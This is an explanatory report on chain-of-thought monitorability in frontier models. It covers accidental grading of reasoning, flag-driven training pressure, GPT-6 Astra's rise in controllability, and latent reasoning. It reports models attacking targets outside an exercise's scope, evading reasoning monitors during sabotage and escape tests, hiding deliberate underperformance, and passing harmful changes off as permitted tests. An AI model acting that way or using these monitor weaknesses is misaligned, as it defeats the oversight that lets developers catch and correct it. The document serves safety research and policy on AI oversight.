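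OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a later model may also inherit reasoning that an earlier model learned to write under training pressure. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase CoT controllability, which is how often a model can change its reasoning text in a requested way while still doing the task. The paper notes that controllability is an imperfect proxy for monitorability, since being able to change the text on request isn't the same as hiding a plan in practice.

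### Accidental grading in production

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally shown models' reasoning to the graders used in training. Companies use many graders, usually language models, across many training environments, and one misconfigured grader can put the reasoning back under training pressure.

OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several GPT-5 releases. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that, in the worst case, under 3.8% of samples had their reasoning exposed to a grader. The company found the errors by running a new automatic detection system on past training runs. It had shown a draft to Redwood, whose *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking.

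OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. It had three kinds of evidence:

1. Graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same rewards as graders that couldn't.
2. The models' scores on the monitorability evaluations by Guan and colleagues stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no change in its score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
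3. In separate experiments, the company put deliberate pressure on certain properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounds. The amounts it tried were not enough to change them, and all but one of these experiments exposed more samples than the training of any released model had.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have raised about deploying these models. The evidence makes a large, easily measured effect unlikely, but it is less useful for ruling out a small effect on something rare.

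For the first kind of evidence, the limit is the noise in the graders. Two graders that can't see the reasoning but have slightly different prompts might disagree on, say, 3% of attempts. If access to the reasoning changed the score in only 1% of cases, the comparison could easily miss it. But 1% could still matter because frontier training runs are so large. The review supposes, for illustration, a run of ten trillion tokens. If the affected grader scored 1.5% of them and the reasoning changed 1% of its scores, the pressure would cover:

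10,000,000,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens

Redwood's reviewer thinks this could be more training than most published research on the subject used. The calculation assumes that weak pressure on many samples has about the same effect as strong pressure on proportionally fewer. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, but suspects that the teams running this training know much more about it. OpenAI does not publish the scale of its training, for commercial reasons.

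The monitorability score could miss a different problem. Suppose the model's reasoning mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its reasoning about everything else stayed the same. The score would not change, because it averages over other kinds of behaviour. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, 1.5% of all attempts were affected, so the grader would have marked down 0.1% of that 1.5%, or about 1.5 in 100,000 attempts. (The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which seems to be an error.) OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

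The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the exposure suppressed something of this kind. Even then, a live monitor might lose little, because the reviewer expects that the model's reasoning would still usually reveal an attempt to take a damaging action. Researchers who read the reasoning to find out whether a model has bad goals would lose more, since they might miss a warning before any harmful action occurred.

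How convincing this evidence is depends partly on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The company added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing the report. The reviewer found the report reasonable if the remaining gaps have harmless explanations, but "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumes that OpenAI would report selectively. An outside reviewer could resolve more of this doubt with access to the size of the training runs and a sample of the exposed reasoning.

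Anthropic's exposure affected a larger share of training. A technical error let the reward function see the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood describes two earlier cases. In one, a separate error exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. In the other, Opus 4's reasoning was exposed, seemingly because of confusion within the company about whether it wanted to avoid training on the reasoning at all.

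The 8% and 1.5% figures don't show which company's models were affected more, because the effect also depends on how strongly the graders reacted to the reasoning and how much training took place. Redwood thinks the exposure significantly reduces confidence that Mythos's reasoning would reveal any intent to misbehave. But Greenblatt thinks indirect pressure from grading outputs does more than these accidents to explain why Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning. He also expects this kind of training to mainly affect whether a model writes down thoughts it doesn't need to write down. If so, the accidents would weaken the propensity argument more than the necessity argument.

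Redwood's stronger criticism is of the process. It suggests that someone who inspected 100 random inputs to the graders would probably have found the larger error. If 8% of inputs contained reasoning and the samples were independent, the chance of seeing at least one would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For the earlier error, which had a rate of 0.01%, the chance would be about 1%. A developer needs an automated check for errors that rare. One method is to change only the reasoning in a finished attempt and test whether the reward changes by more than its usual random variation.

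Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours of work, and setting up a reasonably reliable process to prevent it a couple of person-weeks. These estimates are rough, since Redwood calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation. Redwood also says that Anthropic relied little on CoT monitoring in its risk report and probably takes more care with the safeguards it does depend on. In the same post, written before OpenAI disclosed its own errors, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of training pressure, so outsiders evidently had no way to tell whether it had.

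In its review of OpenAI's report, Redwood also doubts that the small amount of accidental grading deserves most of the attention, because training on outputs and on text written by earlier models could plausibly have affected monitorability more. A company could therefore pass every check for reasoning exposed to graders and still have a model whose reasoning is less informative than before.

### What a developer does with a flag

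A live monitor produces flags all the time, and whether they put training pressure on later models depends on what its operators do with them.

| Use of the flag | What it changes | How it can favour misbehaviour that the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the action | The current run | Through retries, or if the run later becomes training data |
| Repair the environment | The rewards available in later training | Loopholes that only unflagged hacks use stay open |
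| Select a checkpoint | Which version of the model the developer keeps | A version with less revealing reasoning can look safer |
| Lower the reward | How likely the model is to write similar text again | Unflagged hacks earn more than flagged ones |

Stopping an action doesn't change the model's weights, so it is the safest of these for the reasoning. But it still selects among the agent's attempts if the agent can try again. Suppose 90% of an agent's attempts are hacks, and the monitor catches 95% of them and never flags honest work. Out of 100 attempts, the 10 honest ones and 4.5 of the hacks get through, so about 31% of the accepted work is hacked. That is far below 90%, but far above the 5% someone might expect from a monitor with 95% recall.

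Blocking a flagged hack during training acts as a penalty. If the agent fails the task because the monitor blocked the hack, the hack earns a reward of 0, while an unflagged hack still earns 1. This has almost the same effect on training as adding the monitor to the reward formula.

The same can happen later if the developer removes flagged sessions from its records and trains a new model on the rest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions contain misbehaviour and the monitor's recall is 80%. The filter removes 80 of the 100, so the new model sees much less misbehaviour, but the 20 examples it does see all contain reasoning that got past the monitor.

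When the monitor helped OpenAI's staff find widespread hacks, they repaired the environment. The advantage of a repair over a penalty is that it removes the reward for using that loophole, whether or not the reasoning mentions it. But Baker and colleagues point out that if staff fix only the bugs the monitor flags, hacks with unrevealing reasoning keep their reward, and training could gradually strengthen them. They call this pressure very small and had found no evidence of it in their own runs. Staff could reduce it further by also reviewing, for example, a random sample of unflagged attempts that earned high rewards.

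Selecting a checkpoint means choosing among saved versions of a model from different points in training. Suppose version A cheats in 10% of attempts and the monitor catches 95% of its cheating, while version B cheats in 20% and the monitor catches 20%. The monitor flags cheating in 9.5% of A's attempts and 4% of B's, so a developer who chose the version with fewer flags would pick the one that cheats twice as often. Redwood's post on Anthropic warns about this kind of selection, which may favour misbehaviour that is harder to see. One choice among a few versions exerts far less pressure than a penalty on millions of attempts, but the effect could still build up if a developer makes such choices for every new model.

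OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) says that the company tracks misalignment flags across training steps and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. Pausing because flags have risen seems fairly safe, since it prompts people to look for the cause. Modifying the run until the flags go away is riskier, because the modification may have changed only what the model writes. A developer can guard against this by measuring monitorability separately, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company does during training and before deployment. In the example above, a test with known cheating would have shown that the monitor's recall on version B was only 20%.

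In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi takes a stricter view. He argues that a developer who trains on the signal used for detection will lose sight of what the model is doing in the ways that matter most, and he calls the optimization pressure available from such a signal precious. Read strictly, this would rule out most of the uses in the table. But a monitor is of little use unless the developer acts on what it finds, so the realistic aim is to use flags where they do the most good for the least pressure. Stopping a harmful action or fixing a serious loophole seems worth that pressure, but a small improvement in a benchmark score doesn't.

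### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

OpenAI now runs its monitor on frontier reinforcement learning runs as well as on its staff's own use of agents, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The monitor therefore judges the model's reasoning in the same runs that reward the model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the October post that introduced this system, treats monitoring "without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion" as a separate problem. The company's main precaution is to keep the reasoning away from automated graders, so it treated the cases disclosed in May as errors and built a scanner to find them.

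The monitor and the graders therefore need different permissions. The monitor should be able to read everything, including the reasoning. Graders should receive the task and the output, but not the reasoning or the monitor's verdict. The verdict needs to be hidden too because a grader that can see a flag raised by the reasoning is indirectly grading the reasoning. Redwood's suggested test would also catch this, since changing the reasoning would change the flag and then the reward.

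Developers also need a way to notice if the separation has failed. The tasks that Baker and colleagues built are a good template, because a program could detect the cheating without reading the reasoning. If the true rate of cheating on such tasks stays level while the monitor's flags fall, the reasoning has probably become less informative. If both fall, the model has probably improved. These tasks cover only simple kinds of cheating, and a model that recognises them as tests may behave differently. A good result is therefore only partial reassurance about more serious misconduct.

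OpenAI notes that safeguards that block an action also limit what it can learn about how the model would have acted without them. If the monitor halts an agent at the first sign of a plan to disable an alarm, nobody finds out whether the agent would have carried out the plan. A developer can study that in a sealed copy of the environment, where the action does no damage, but has to keep the results out of the reward there too.

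### Training reasoning to be more informative

Some researchers want to use training pressure to make reasoning easier to monitor instead. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's output, measured as mutual information. The method needs no labels for good or bad behaviour and no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

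The method improved monitorability in three models that training had made harder to monitor. Training had compressed the first model's reasoning, taught the second to get past a monitor, and exposed the third to synthetic documents. In models whose reasoning had not been damaged, the method also made CoT monitors and activation probes better at predicting unsafe responses.

One reason for caution is that reasoning can reveal more about the output without revealing more about the property the monitor is meant to detect, as with the planted bug. Bakker and Anwar's results suggest that the reasoning did reveal more about that property in the cases they tested, but the reward doesn't require it to.

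A repair is also easier to check when researchers damaged the model's reasoning on purpose than when the reasoning drifted, because they know what is missing. A company that suspects its model has stopped mentioning some rare kind of goal wouldn't know what the restored reasoning should contain. In that case, avoiding the training pressure is probably easier than reversing its effects.

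## Newer models that write less or steer what they write

A model's reasoning can become less useful to a monitor even if no grader ever reads it. The case for monitoring depends on models needing written reasoning for hard tasks and struggling to keep information out of it. To test whether a model needs written reasoning, researchers stop it from writing any and measure which tasks it can still solve, called its no-CoT ability. To test whether it struggles to keep information out, they measure its CoT controllability, the ability to change its reasoning text on request.

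A rise in either measure weakens the signal. A model with more control over its reasoning could omit a plan from the text or describe it as something harmless. A model with more no-CoT ability could plan more of a harmful act before writing anything, leaving the monitor with only the action to judge.

Both measures concern what a model is able to do, but monitorability also depends on what it usually does, so neither measures it directly. A model might obey an instruction to reason in capital letters and still write "I'LL SKIP ALL THE TESTS", which any monitor could read. A model that fails every such instruction might still never mention a hint that changed its answer. And a model that can solve a problem without written reasoning may write the reasoning out anyway when it has the chance.

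### Low scores in early 2026

The standard test of controllability is CoT-Control, from OpenAI's March 2026 post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. It has more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords, using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

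OpenAI and its academic partners tested 13 models. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists five from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and five open-weight models. OpenAI reports scores from 0.1% to 15.4%, while The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's range covers "current" frontier models, so it may exclude Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about a year old by then. In both accounts, most models scored below 10%.

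The models seemed to understand the task. According to The Decoder, they scored between 38% and 69% when the instruction applied to their final output instead. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times.

Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off at larger sizes. Longer reasoning reduced control. Reinforcement learning also reduced it, at least in one small open model trained on maths, whose score fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points. The researchers also searched automatically for prompts that would increase control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

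OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. It also said that nobody understood why the scores were low or knew whether they would stay low. It promised to report them for future models as an early warning.

### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

The warning came within six months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, compares three of the company's models on reasoning traces of similar length, because longer traces are harder to control:

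| Model | Traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The increase appeared in all three question sets and all eight kinds of instruction that OpenAI reported. In one example, the models were told to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything else. The two older models discussed the instruction and then the likely answer. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still answered correctly. This question mainly requires recall, so Astra didn't need its reasoning to answer it. But Astra also followed complicated formatting rules throughout long calculations that it was using to reach an answer.

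The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own controllability test, in which Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. AISI also measured no-CoT ability on competition maths problems as a time horizon, meaning how long humans take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Sol's horizon was 3.6 minutes and Astra's was 30.9 minutes, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. OpenAI found the same pattern in its own tests, including on tasks that require an immediate numerical answer, where the model can't move its working into tool calls or the final text. OpenAI does not plan to offer customers a version of Astra with reasoning switched off.

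AISI also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol and that its traces contain more phrases with no clear meaning. The traces remain generally understandable, but AISI has preliminary evidence that they become harder to follow later in tasks with many steps, where a monitor for agents would mostly operate.

### What a monitor loses on ordinary tasks

OpenAI also ran Guan and colleagues' monitorability evaluations, with Sol as the monitor. Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths when the monitor read only the reasoning, and at most output lengths when it read both the reasoning and the actions. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only the actions.

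Most of the loss came from Astra writing less than Sol, with shorter traces and more that were empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote as much as Sol, the gap closed on several tests, including one on coding tasks with no honest solution and one in which the model secretly carries out a harmful side task. This suggests that a developer could recover part of the signal by making the model reason for longer, which would take more time and compute.

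Astra remained harder to monitor at equal length on two tests, one of destructive actions and one in which a patient's stated opinion sways a health answer. An added cue shifted its answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra's shorter traces tended to describe a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol's were more explicit about bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate hiding, and it attributes most of that gap to where the monitor drew the line between acceptable and suspicious.

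Action-only monitoring improved for different reasons on different tests. On two tests, Astra's final answers more often stated that they relied on the cue. On the side-task test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully. A more skilled later model with the same aims would lose that advantage.

Astra's reasoning can still reveal misconduct. In AISI's simulated security exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to produce such behaviour, Astra discussed the permitted scope in every trace, so a monitor would have had relevant reasoning to read. But Astra also often speculated that the environment was simulated, and it may behave differently when it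 believes the targets are real.

### When the model has a reason to hide

OpenAI then told Astra to do harmful things without getting caught. OpenAI ran these tests in isolated environments and removed the harmful instruction from the record before a monitor read it.

| Test | Monitor that reads only the reasoning | Monitor that also reads the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a planted target | Caught every attack when the prompt didn't mention a monitor, far fewer when it did | Caught every attack |
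| Sabotage in a copy of OpenAI's systems | Astra evaded it much more often than Sol did | Almost no evasion of a monitor built for the test |
| Escape from a restricted environment | Astra evaded it, mostly at low reasoning effort | No evasion |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice questions | Below 11% recall when told to evade | Close to zero recall from the first stage of OpenAI's general monitor |

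In the first test, Astra wrote less when the prompt mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, even without being asked to hide anything. Some successful attacks consisted entirely of tool calls, with no reasoning text, even at the highest reasoning settings. OpenAI had to instruct Astra to carry out the attack because it rarely did so on its own. The result shows how Astra behaves once it is doing something harmful, not how often it starts.

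The effect of knowing about the monitor varied. In the multiple-choice test, mentioning the monitor made no clear difference, and Astra hid its underperformance only when told to. Sol was given the same instruction but was still caught nearly every time.

The reasoning also matters most in the multiple-choice test. An action-only monitor can recognise an attack from its commands, but a deliberately wrong answer looks the same as one given out of ignorance, so if the reasoning doesn't reveal the motive, almost nothing else will. The two monitors in that row looked for different things, one for underperformance specifically and the other for misalignment in general, but OpenAI itself concludes that it would probably be unable to catch covert underperformance reliably. This weakens its other tests too, because a model that can hide deliberate failure could appear less capable than it is. Astra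 could even make itself less monitorable when asked to during a monitorability evaluation, though it seemed unable to make itself more monitorable.

Monitors that read actions also have limits. OpenAI's live system gives each incident a priority and pages the security team only for those with the highest. Astra sometimes kept its sabotage below that priority. In one example, it presented a harmful change as a permitted test alongside real work, and a monitor with access to everything accepted the explanation.

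An OpenAI experiment supports the necessity argument. OpenAI gave Astra a programming task and, as a secret side task, a maths problem that it needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. A monitor that looked for unrelated maths in the full record always found it. OpenAI infers that Astra can't use ordinary text to hide reasoning it depends on, so the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning.

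That inference holds best when the whole harmful task needs long reasoning of a recognisable kind. In the thyroid experiments by Bürger and colleagues, a model needed its reasoning but still left out the factor that mattered. With a no-CoT horizon of half an hour, more misconduct is possible without written reasoning.

### The models after Astra

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents two later models as giving better results with fewer output tokens. On one benchmark of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra used 22% fewer output tokens than GPT-6 Astra. This saves customers money because they pay for output tokens, but if the reduction comes from shorter reasoning, a monitor has less to read.

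*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the system card's summary as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring "in some tests". The decline in monitorability therefore seems to have continued, though by how much is unclear. Monitors that also read the actions could still catch the particular sabotage and escape attempts that OpenAI tried.

Giving a monitor the full reasoning can make it miss more violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed runs where GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions and 51% when it also received the full reasoning.

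Most earlier studies found the opposite. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs or explain the drop, so the result doesn't support a general conclusion. One possible cause is that the agent's reasoning persuaded the monitor, a risk that led Anthropic to remove the reasoning from its classifier's input. AISI also warns that models from one family may share blind spots, which would make their failures correlated. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

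The result suggests a simple precaution. A developer can run an action-only check separately and keep its flags regardless of the result from a second monitor that reads the reasoning. A plausible explanation then can't cancel a flag based on the action alone. This produces more false alarms, because a harmless action has to pass both checks.

### Why models write less

The March finding that reinforcement learning reduced controllability in the small maths model doesn't hold generally, because Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning. In the system card, OpenAI says it is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the reasoning was involved, and quite confident that architecture changes don't explain the rise. It found that controllability rose along with no-CoT ability.

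A correlation doesn't show which caused the other, or whether something else caused both. A model that needs its reasoning less has more freedom over what it writes there, as in the wooden desk example, so greater no-CoT ability could itself make control easier.

OpenAI's November study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looks at the causes more broadly. It covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and considers four influences: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training data that other models wrote. Each could plausibly reduce what a monitor sees:

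- Better pretraining lets a model do more work for each token it writes.
- A change in architecture can add computation between tokens.
- Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reach the same reward with less text.
- Data written by an earlier model can pass on that model's habits.

Inc. Russia reports that newer models increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out detailed steps. It says the study links this loss of transparency to growing ability, and also to architecture, training methods and attempts to save computation. The link to architecture can be consistent with September's statement about architecture, which concerned only controllability, because architecture could still have affected how much a model can do without writing.

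The study also found that models with more control over their reasoning weren't always better at evading monitors. The researchers expect that as models become more capable, developers will need new kinds of oversight that combine the reasoning text with analysis of actions, results and the model's internal processes.

These causes call for different responses. If a training choice caused most of the decline, a developer could reverse it, and OpenAI says it is looking for ways to do so. If general capability caused most of it, stronger models will tend to be harder to monitor, and a developer could only slow the loss by accepting longer and more expensive reasoning.

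### Reasoning that never becomes text

An architecture can also move reasoning out of the text by design. A standard Transformer must write a token before it can build further on a result from its top layers. A looped transformer, also known as recurrent depth, runs the same layers several times before the next token. The model still writes a chain of thought but can compute more between tokens. Latent reasoning feeds the numerical state from the final layer back in as the next input instead of a written token, which leaves a monitor no reasoning text to read.

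Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note media reports that Astra uses a looped design, though OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. They know of no frontier model with confirmed latent reasoning, but they expect competition to push developers towards latent reasoning because it could be faster and more capable.

In August 2026, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov tested how much monitoring would survive such a change in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* They compared four versions of a small Llama model with one billion parameters: one wrote out its steps, one answered at once, and two reasoned in internal states. On school maths problems, the version with written steps got 62% right, the two that reasoned in internal states got about 56%, and the one that answered at once got 26%. Reasoning in internal states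 therefore provided much of the accuracy gain that came from written steps.

The prompt sometimes included a hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and the monitor had to detect whether the model relied on it. Because each model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, the researchers could label each case individually:

relied on the hint = the answer changed when the hint was added, and the new answer matched the hint

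The researchers used the correct answer as the hint, because a model whose answer matched a wrong hint would almost always have copied it, and the monitor could detect that from the answer alone. The models differed in how often they followed hints, so the researchers trained them all to exploit hints and compared them at a range of hint-following rates.

They then tried three main kinds of monitor: language models that read whatever text the model produced, monitors that read a translation of its internal states into words, and an activation probe that read those states directly.

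The probe was the most consistent across tasks and kinds of reasoning. Monitors that read written steps could match it on maths, where a model that copied the hint often showed working that led to a different answer. On general-knowledge questions, many lines of reasoning can support the same answer, so there was less mismatch to find. A monitor trained to read translations of the internal states matched the probe on maths but not on the other questions. The monitors transferred well to new maths problems but less well to new general-knowledge questions.

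Ferreira and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning isn't necessarily less monitorable, and that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more. The result is encouraging for detecting hints, but it doesn't show that a probe could replace a written chain of thought in general. They trained the probe on labelled examples of the behaviour they wanted to detect, which a developer can produce for a planted hint but not for misconduct that nobody has thought of. Someone who reads "This should skip all tests" can recognise the hack without having seen earlier examples of it. The models were also tiny by current standards, and none had a reason to hide anything.

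### Whether alignment can make up the loss

OpenAI released Astra knowing that it was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model's alignment the company's "primary lever" against misbehaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection that also shows where alignment needs work. On this view, a model that seldom misbehaves can be safer than one that misbehaves often, even if its reasoning is somewhat harder to read. OpenAI reports that Astra respects security restrictions more often than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misalignment in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

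The argument is sound in principle, but the evidence for better alignment partly depends on the signal that has weakened. As in the earlier example of choosing between checkpoints, a model can receive fewer flags because the monitor catches less of its misbehaviour. That probably isn't the whole explanation here, since serious misbehaviour tends to be visible in the actions, where Astra is easier to monitor, but the flag counts alone can't rule it out.

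Another weakness of alignment tests is that a model may behave well when it suspects a test but differently in ordinary work. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo therefore judged that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about alignment either way. Exame reports that in a related OpenAI study from November, six models mentioned this possibility in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test but in only 5% to 24% of the real coding sessions examined.

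Critics think the release crossed a safety line. Gizmodo contrasted OpenAI's promise of extra CoT monitoring for Astra with the company's own finding that Astra's reasoning had become much harder to monitor. After the GPT-6.2 release, thezvi wrote that OpenAI seemed to have no plan to fix the problem and should expect its monitoring to have little value, now or soon, "where it matters". The claim about having no plan is too strong, because OpenAI's stated intentions include research on reversing the rise in controllability, on activation monitoring and on training that encourages monitorability. None of these has yet been shown to restore the monitorability that Astra lost.

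OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has given one reason not to rely on alignment. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* quotes him as saying that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment". If alignment might fall behind, the extra layer of monitoring matters most in the models that are hardest to monitor.

According to Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı*, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang called for CoT monitoring to be preserved after OpenAI dismissed them. OpenAI says it dismissed them because they broke its policies and shared sensitive information with an outside safety organisation, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also says it supports continued work on CoT monitoring.

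In the system card, OpenAI promises not to accept further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment holds outside training. OpenAI doesn't say where the limit is, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra came closer to it or passed it.

### Proposals for disclosure

Davies and Bearman, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want developers to publish enough for outsiders to follow the trend. They chose five indicators from 21 candidates, one for each condition that they think monitoring depends on:

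| Condition | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| The model needs to write its reasoning | Raw reasoning and details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders |
| People can read the reasoning | A legibility score |
| The reasoning reflects the real computation | Scores on a range of faithfulness tests |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that evades it |
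| The reasoning adds to what the actions show | The monitor's performance with and without the reasoning |

The first indicator supports the others, because outsiders can't check a developer's scores without seeing the traces. The last indicator would have made AISI's result easy to spot. The monitor's miss rate was 32 percentage points higher with the reasoning than without it, which gives a negative score on that measure.

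An audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that no company had reported all five, but at least one had reported each. The problem also extends beyond OpenAI. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible and informative, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models.

Disclosure could help developers that want to keep their models monitorable but worry that competitors will save money by not doing so. Davies and Bearman also expect a publicly reported decline in monitorability to damage a company's reputation. They acknowledge that Astra is a difficult case for this argument, because OpenAI published the decline, attracted heavy criticism and released the model anyway.

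Their proposal lets each developer choose its evaluation, so that companies can adopt better methods and have less opportunity to train for a fixed test. This makes results harder to compare, even within one company. OpenAI reported controllability of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking at 10,000 characters and 60.9% for Astra at around 1,000 tokens. The Astra trace is much shorter and so easier to control, which means a reader can't work out from the two figures how much controllability changed. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend that evaluators inside the companies, or an independent verification body, repeat the audit with deeper access.

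## The time and compute needed to read long traces

Making newer models reason for longer can recover some of the signal they have lost, but it also gives the monitor more to read. With a blocking check, the agent does nothing until the monitor has finished.

### How long one check takes

The delay from a single check has three parts:

delay = waiting time + (new input tokens ÷ reading speed) + (verdict tokens ÷ writing speed)

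Waiting time covers network delay and any time spent queuing for a free processor. New input tokens are those the monitor hasn't processed in an earlier call. Verdict tokens include any reasoning the monitor writes before it decides.

A monitor reads tokens much faster than it writes them. The whole input is available when the call starts, so the GPU (the processor that runs the model) can process thousands of tokens at once. The monitor has to write its verdict one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each new token.

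By rough arithmetic, an Nvidia H100 GPU running a model that uses 25.6 billion parameters per token would read about 7,800 tokens a second but write at most about 65. Reading takes about 51 billion operations per token, or two per parameter, and a plausible working rate is 400 trillion operations a second. Memory bandwidth limits writing. At two bytes per parameter, the GPU has to move about 51 gigabytes for each token, and it can move 3.35 terabytes a second.

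A monitor that answers with one word therefore spends nearly all its working time reading, while one that reasons first spends most of it writing, unless the input is very long. Longer reasoning by the monitor takes more time but tends to improve detection.

### Measurements on one GPU

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) timed a CoT monitor and an activation probe on a single H100. The agents were open-weight models doing simulated jobs such as exporting data or granting access. In each job, one fact, such as a line in a policy, decided whether the critical action was authorised. The monitor was Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched on.

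| What the researchers timed | Time |
|---|---|
| One turn by the gpt-oss-20b agent | 5.8 seconds |
| One turn by the Gemma-4-26B agent | 8.8 seconds |
| One turn by the Qwen3.8-27B agent | 30 seconds |
| One call to the CoT monitor | 33 seconds |
| Scoring an action with the probe, including an extra pass through the agent model | 32 to 97 milliseconds |
| The probe's own calculation, on an ordinary processor | 9 to 19 microseconds |

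The model timings come from a sample of 24 actions, with the GPU handling one call at a time. About one monitor call in ten took longer than 55 seconds.

The monitor wrote an average of 1,823 tokens per call. Over 33 seconds, that is about 55 tokens a second, close to the memory limit worked out above, so writing accounts for nearly all of the delay. The paper reports that the monitor's total was about 4,000 tokens per action. The paper's compute figures fit that total only if it includes the tokens the monitor wrote, which leaves roughly 2,000 to read, and reading those takes a fraction of a second. The researchers capped the monitor's reasoning at 3,000 tokens, which would take about 54 seconds at this speed. The slowest calls probably hit the cap, and without it they could have taken longer.

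When the GPU handled 24 calls together, each used 3.2 seconds of GPU time, about a tenth as much as a call handled alone, because the GPU could fetch the parameters once for the whole batch. But the batch occupied the GPU for about 76 seconds, so an individual verdict may take longer to arrive.

Even with caching, one check by the monitor took between 4 and 64 times as much computation as the agent's own turn. The ratio was highest when the agent was gpt-oss, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token.

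The extra time and compute bought little additional detection at the moment before the action. The researchers set the monitor's threshold to match the probe's false-alarm rate, which they had fixed at about 10% of authorised critical actions:

| What the agent's instructions said | Violations the CoT monitor flagged | Violations the probe flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about monitoring | 92% | 90% |
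| Its reasoning was monitored | 90% | 89% |
| Keep permissions out of the reasoning | 96% | 85% |

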